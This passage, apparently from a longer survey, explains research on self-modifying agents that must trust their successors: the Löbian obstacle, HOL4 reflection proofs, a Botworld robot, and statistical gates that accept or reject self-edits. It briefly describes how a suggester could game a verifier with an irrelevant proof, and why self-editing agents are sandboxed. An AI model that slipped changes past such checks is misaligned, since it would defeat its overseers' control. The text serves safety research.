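- *The action really programs the node.* After o and a, the node A′ behaves as π′ prescribes with probability 1.

The fourth condition lets the parent replace the expected utility of a with the expected utility of a world in which A′ follows π′. The structural argument, applied to each observation the child might make, then shows that a meets the criterion.

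Certainty about the fourth condition is more than a real agent could have. Soares names cosmic rays, unexpected failures and other agents that want to control the same node. He therefore drops that condition and strengthens the second one. The parent now has to prove that

P(failure) × (utility if programming fails) + P(success) × (utility of the child's default) ≥ utility of the parent's default

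Suppose the child's default is worth 0.5, a failed attempt 0.1 and the parent's default 0.45. With a 95% chance of success, the left-hand side is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.48, and the parent may go ahead. With an 85% chance it is 0.44, and the parent must keep its default. Soares shows that with this condition his proof is the same as Fallenstein and Soares's, with the graph defining the terms of their sum.

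The graph doesn't help with the third condition, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises. T can't be the same theory as T′, so the parent can approve a similar agent but not an identical one. T₇ and T₆ would meet the condition, but only for seven generations. Neighbouring theories in Herreshoff's series would also meet it, but they prove some false theorems.

Soares's example is Botworld, a simulated grid on which robots move and build other robots. Its causal graph has nodes for every square at every moment, for what happens there between one moment and the next, for each robot, and for each tick of a robot's processor. An agent that knows the rules well enough can prove the fourth condition for a robot on a neighbouring square at the next moment, and for any robot it can build itself.

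## 2015 to 2026: Building such agents, with theorem provers and with statistical tests

Until 2015, the arguments for trusting a successor existed only on paper. Fallenstein and Kumar then worked out one of them in a theorem prover, a program that accepts a statement only if every step of its proof follows from fixed rules. They chose parametric polymorphism, in which each agent proves its successors safe for an unspecified number of steps. MIRI reported that Fallenstein did this because researchers who study only the mathematics may misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie.

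### A theorem prover that reasons about proofs in its own logic

Fallenstein and Kumar used HOL4, a prover for higher-order logic (HOL), in which one can make statements about all numbers, all functions and all sets of functions. They wanted theorems of the form

if ⌜φ⌝ is provable, then φ

where ⌜φ⌝ is the formula φ treated as data, a tree of symbols that a program can take apart. This is the soundness schema again, so the two halves of the sentence can't refer to quite the same theory. *Outer HOL* is the logic in which HOL4 proves its theorems. *Inner HOL* is a description of that logic inside outer HOL, with its formulas, rules and proofs as data. The word "provable" refers to inner HOL, while the conclusion φ is a statement of outer HOL.

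The proof has two parts. The first is a theorem from Kumar's earlier work with other logicians that everything provable in inner HOL is true in every model of it. The second links one particular model to the objects of outer HOL. In inner HOL, "the number after x" is a small tree of labels, and its value in the model is some set. Drawing a conclusion about the actual number x + 1 requires knowing that this set stands for it.

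Fallenstein and Kumar therefore build a model in which every outer object has a representative and no two objects share one. Their program works through a formula from its smallest parts up to the whole, proving at each stage that the value of the inner expression is the representative of the outer one. The last stage gives a theorem that ⌜φ⌝ is true in the model if and only if φ is true.

Constants that work for many types of data caused the most trouble. Length, for example, is defined for lists of numbers, lists of truth values, lists of lists, and so on without end. The program handles only the finitely many versions that occur in the formula it is given. MIRI counts these constants among the difficulties that the earlier theoretical work had not made obvious.

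### What the principle costs

The model has to be a universe of sets so large that the constructions of HOL never lead out of it. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that outer HOL has a type μ whose size is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which means three things:

- μ is larger than the set of whole numbers.
- If a set is smaller than μ, the set of all its subsets is also smaller than μ.
- Fewer than μ sets, each smaller than μ, still make a set smaller than μ when someone combines them.

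If μ is also larger than HOL's basic type of individuals, HOL4 proves the reflection principle for any φ that doesn't mention μ. This includes a false φ such as 0 = 1, for which the principle amounts to the statement that inner HOL is consistent. The assumption is stronger than the proof needs, but set theorists have studied it for a long time, so a reader can judge it more easily than an assumption invented for this proof.

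Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because inner HOL has only the ordinary axioms and can't use the assumption about μ. For the same reason the principle works only once, so an operating system that relied on it to approve an update could not approve a version that relied on it too. With n + 1 inaccessible cardinals, outer HOL can trust proofs that assume n, which gives the finite stack of theories again, with cardinals as its levels.

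Parametric polymorphism replaces the number of levels with a variable. Write LCA(t) for "there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before". Safe(t, v) still means that version v and its successors behave safely for t updates. The operating system may install v only if it has a proof in inner HOL of

for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v)

and otherwise it keeps its present version. The designers want to prove the same sentence about the first version, v₀:

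1. For t = 0, they check directly that v₀ is safe until its first update.
2. For t + 1, assume LCA(t + 1). They have to show that any v that v₀ may install is safe for t updates.
3. v₀ installs v only with a proof of the required sentence. Since LCA(t + 1) holds, inner HOL has a model in which LCA(t) is true. The sentence is true in that model, so Safe(t, v) is true there, and by the link between inner and outer HOL it is true outside as well.
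4. Therefore v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates.

Step 3 uses up one cardinal and one update together. Whoever writes the proof for v can use the same steps for v's successors, so every version can keep the same replacement rule.

The designers must still assume that LCA(t) holds for every t. This assumption holds in some models of HOL if there is a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal κ with κ inaccessible cardinals below it. Here t counts both cardinals and updates, whereas κ in the theory Tκ corresponded to nothing in the world. If there were only five nested inaccessible cardinals, the theorem would guarantee the file's protection through five updates but not the sixth.

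An older theorem prover, Milawa, can replace its own proof checker without any such assumption. It accepts a new checker only if it has a proof that the old one could already prove everything the new one accepts. Otherwise it keeps the old checker. The proof is only about what each checker can prove, so the theorems don't have to be shown true inside the system. The new checker may be faster or accept shorter proofs, but it can never prove anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest instead requiring a proof that the new checker is sound, which would let it prove more than the old one, but they left this for later work.

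### What the reviewers missed in it

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was considering a grant to MIRI, sent the paper to anonymous experts. Soares (2016) replied to their reviews in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. One reviewer observed that no self-updating program had yet used the principle. The paper defined what a proof in inner HOL is, but the reviewer could find no program inside HOL that would check one, which a system that installs updates needs. Soares agreed with this criticism in his reply.

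Two other reviewers doubted that the problem matters. They expected future AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helps. One added that agents could build successors to any finite depth if their designers gave them enough soundness axioms. Soares answered that rules of thumb which approximate an unworkable method probably won't work well either, and that finite depth treats a symptom when MIRI wanted to understand the cause. The reviewer is right about finite depth for any actual machine, since a stack with 10¹⁰⁰ levels can be described in one line and the hardware would fail before the levels ran out. Soares was arguing for doing the research, and he wrote that building practical AI out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal". He hoped to get the people who write verification tools to work on programs that change while they run.

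### A robot in Botworld

The follow-on project was to build an agent. Kumar and Fallenstein presented it in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (2017) at a conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California. The agent is a robot in Botworld, the simulated grid that Soares used as an example. Its task is to rewrite itself into a provably safe agent of the same design, where "safe" might mean that a certain robot survives. The agent should also be able to raise the minimum utility it demands, so that a successor can start from a better default than its parent.

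Like Fallenstein and Soares's agent, the program has a suggester and a verifier. On each turn it does the following:

1. It runs the default policy on the current observation, which yields a default command.
2. It passes the observation and this command to the suggester, which returns a command of its own together with a proof.
3. It checks the proof, and checks that the theorem at the end of it has the required form.
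4. It writes out the suggester's command if both checks succeed, and the default command if either fails.

The policy has to choose its default first because the theorem refers to it. The theorem must have the form u(h(π, a)) ≥ u(h(default)), the weak version of the comparison criterion, where u is the utility of the resulting history h. Without the check in step 3, a suggester could attach a valid proof of an irrelevant theorem, such as 2 + 2 = 4, to any command. It could also submit a true theorem about another observation, or about a default worse than the one the policy has just chosen. The verifier therefore has to compare the theorem, symbol by symbol, with the sentence required for this turn.

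To state the inequality, the designers must say what would happen after a command that the robot may never give. They use a *state with a hole*, a description of the whole grid that leaves out the robot's command and the program it will run next. If you fill the hole with a command and a program, you get an ordinary Botworld state, and the rules of the game determine what follows. Suppose the robot can pick up a tool or stand still. One side of the inequality has "pick up the tool" in the hole, the other has "stand still", and everything else on the grid is identical.

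Both sides of the comparison have definite values, so the trick with spurious counterfactuals fails here, as it did in Soares's causal graphs. But filling the hole changes only one robot, so if another robot on the grid runs the same program and would choose in the same way, the comparison still treats that robot as unchanged.

### Four more person-years

Kumar and Fallenstein describe two difficulties at length. One concerns step 2, where the program has to run the suggester. They solved this by splicing the suggester's text into the agent's program. Passing the suggester as data for the program to execute would be more flexible, but proving things about programs that execute data as code was still a research problem. The agent is written for CakeML, a programming language with a verified implementation, which could not yet execute data as code.

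The other difficulty is the size of the proofs. In Botworld, the suggester's theorem involves the rules of the whole game, the utility function and the machinery for parametric polymorphism, and all of these definitions must be reproduced inside the inner logic. The 2015 software rebuilds them one at a time, and the time this takes grows faster than the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein began a second version that treats as many definitions as possible as axioms instead of rebuilding them.

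By early 2017 they had a formal description of Botworld, a design for the agent and part of a proof that the design is correct. The library for parametric polymorphism was unfinished, as was Candle, the theorem prover whose logic the agent was to use. The robot that rewrites itself did not exist. Kumar thought it looked possible to build and estimated that this would take 4 person-years, on top of the more than 25 already put into the tools it depends on. According to Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016), the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from powerful technology, had recommended a grant of $36,750 for the project.

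Two years later, Ramana Kumar told Creighton that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had been a massive undertaking, and that the team now had a better sense of what a prototype would take. The work was not finished within the grant, even though Botworld is the easiest case for a proof about consequences, because its designers know every rule of the world. The presentation ends with a wish for designs that also support reasoning without proofs.

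### Gates that check less

Most later systems keep a default but replace the claim about the whole future with something narrower. Amin's invited paper for the 2026 conference Logic in Computer Science keeps the proofs. Her example is a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs, in which each level can change the rules of the level that runs it. A language model, a search procedure or a person proposes a change, and the small kernel of the theorem prover Lean checks the accompanying proof. If the check fails, the current interpreter stays in place.

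A change must be a *conservative extension*, meaning that it preserves what the original interpreter already does. Amin reports that the gate admits a change giving meaning to expressions that use a number as a function, so that (2 3 4) yields 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, while (+ 1 2) still yields 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof exists that it is conservative. The guarantee holds for any number of changes, but it does not ensure that they are useful. The gate admits pointless additions and rejects changes that correct wrong results in the original. Each gate can be changed through the gate one level up, and Amin lists the theory of such repeated reflection among the open questions.

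Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system is a coding agent that edits its own tools and instructions but can't alter its underlying language model. The researchers test each new version on programming tasks. A version enters an archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The parent also stays in the archive, which serves as the fallback because the search can return to any earlier agent.

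After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The line of versions that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two, at rounds 4 and 56, that scored below their parents, and the comparison criterion would have rejected both. But no version is guaranteed to be better than the last, and Zhang and colleagues kept the agents in isolated environments with time limits. A robot that acts in the world can't undo its earlier actions by returning to an archived version.

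Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, return to a single current program that stays in place by default. A candidate replaces it only if tests show that the candidate is strictly better. The evidence is measured as the winnings of an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets on task after task that the candidate will outscore the current program. If the candidate is no better on average, she can't expect to gain, and the chance that she ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40. With a total error budget of 5%, one of their schedules sets the threshold for adoption at $40 for the first candidate, $120 for the second and $2,200 for the tenth. However many candidates follow, the probability of ever adopting one that is no improvement is at most 5%.

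The Gödel machine had to prove an upper limit on what it would achieve by searching further. Here the gate compares two frozen programs on the same tasks, so it can measure the default's value directly. The result covers only the score on those tasks, not how a change affects later searching. Because candidates can't alter the tests or the gate, the replacement mechanism stays fixed and avoids the Löbian obstacle.

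Wu and colleagues' method does not guarantee improvement, and it can reject good candidates for lack of evidence. Their formula for a simple version of the test gives about 2,000 tasks as enough for an 80% chance of accepting a first candidate that is 10 percentage points better, and about 51,000 for one that is 2 points better. The researchers also tested a looser rule, which adopted every change that looked better on eight tasks. They simulated 2,000 runs of a program that adjusts its own settings, and in 76.5% of them this rule let in at least one change that was no improvement.

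In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) propose a gate that also keeps the current program by default, but lets a candidate be worse by less than a fixed margin. They bound the expected share of accepted changes that lose at least the margin, assuming that a correction term covers the bias from reusing test tasks. In experiments with two language models on three sets of tasks, 45.59% of the changes accepted by a gate that takes any higher score were not improvements. With the new gate the share was 2.78%, and the final scores rose by 24.84 percentage points on average. Losses smaller than the margin can still add up. Under a margin of 1 point, ten accepted changes that each lose 0.9 points lower the score by 9 points, though none violates the margin. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on medical prediction models that studied this kind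 of decline and called it "bio-creep".

*Anytime-valid* tests, like the gambler's, stay valid no matter how often someone checks the results. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses them to control changes to a coding agent's instructions and step limits. A change replaces the current version only if a cautious lower estimate of its gain, reduced further to account for how the change alters the agent's own data, is at most a small tolerance below zero. This rule may therefore reject changes forever, and the paper does not prove that its statistical parts remain valid when combined.

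When the researchers ran this gate alone on 52 software problems, it accepted no changes. The agent solved 36 problems, but the same configuration had solved 29 in a control run, so a gate that trusted single runs could have credited a seven-problem gain to a change that had no effect. The full system solved 34 with this gate switched off, because each round of the gate took about 90 minutes. Across five language models, the full system solved between 22 and 34 problems, one to six more than without the algorithms. If a rejected version of the agent writes a good solution to a problem, the system keeps the solution and may try the version again in a later round, which limits the loss from rejecting it.
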